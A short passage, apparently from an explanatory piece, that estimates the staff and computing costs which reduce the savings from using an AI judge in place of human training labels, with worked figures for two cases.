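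Staff costs also reduce the savings from using an AI judge. Someone has to write its instructions, examine its mistakes and retest it whenever the company changes the underlying model. If this took one more employee at $200,000 a year, the annual saving in case B would fall from $430,000 to $230,000. In case A, the company spends only $80,000 a year on training labels, so hiring someone to automate them would lose money.

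The formula also leaves out computing power for training. Each run in Meta's experiment with hearts used 256 graphics processors for one to two days, or roughly 6,000 to 12,000 processor-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, each run would cost about $18,000 to $37,000, and twelve runs a year would cost about $220,000 to $440,000. That is less than the human labels in case B originally cost, but more than the $192,000 they cost once an AI judge supplies most of the training labels.
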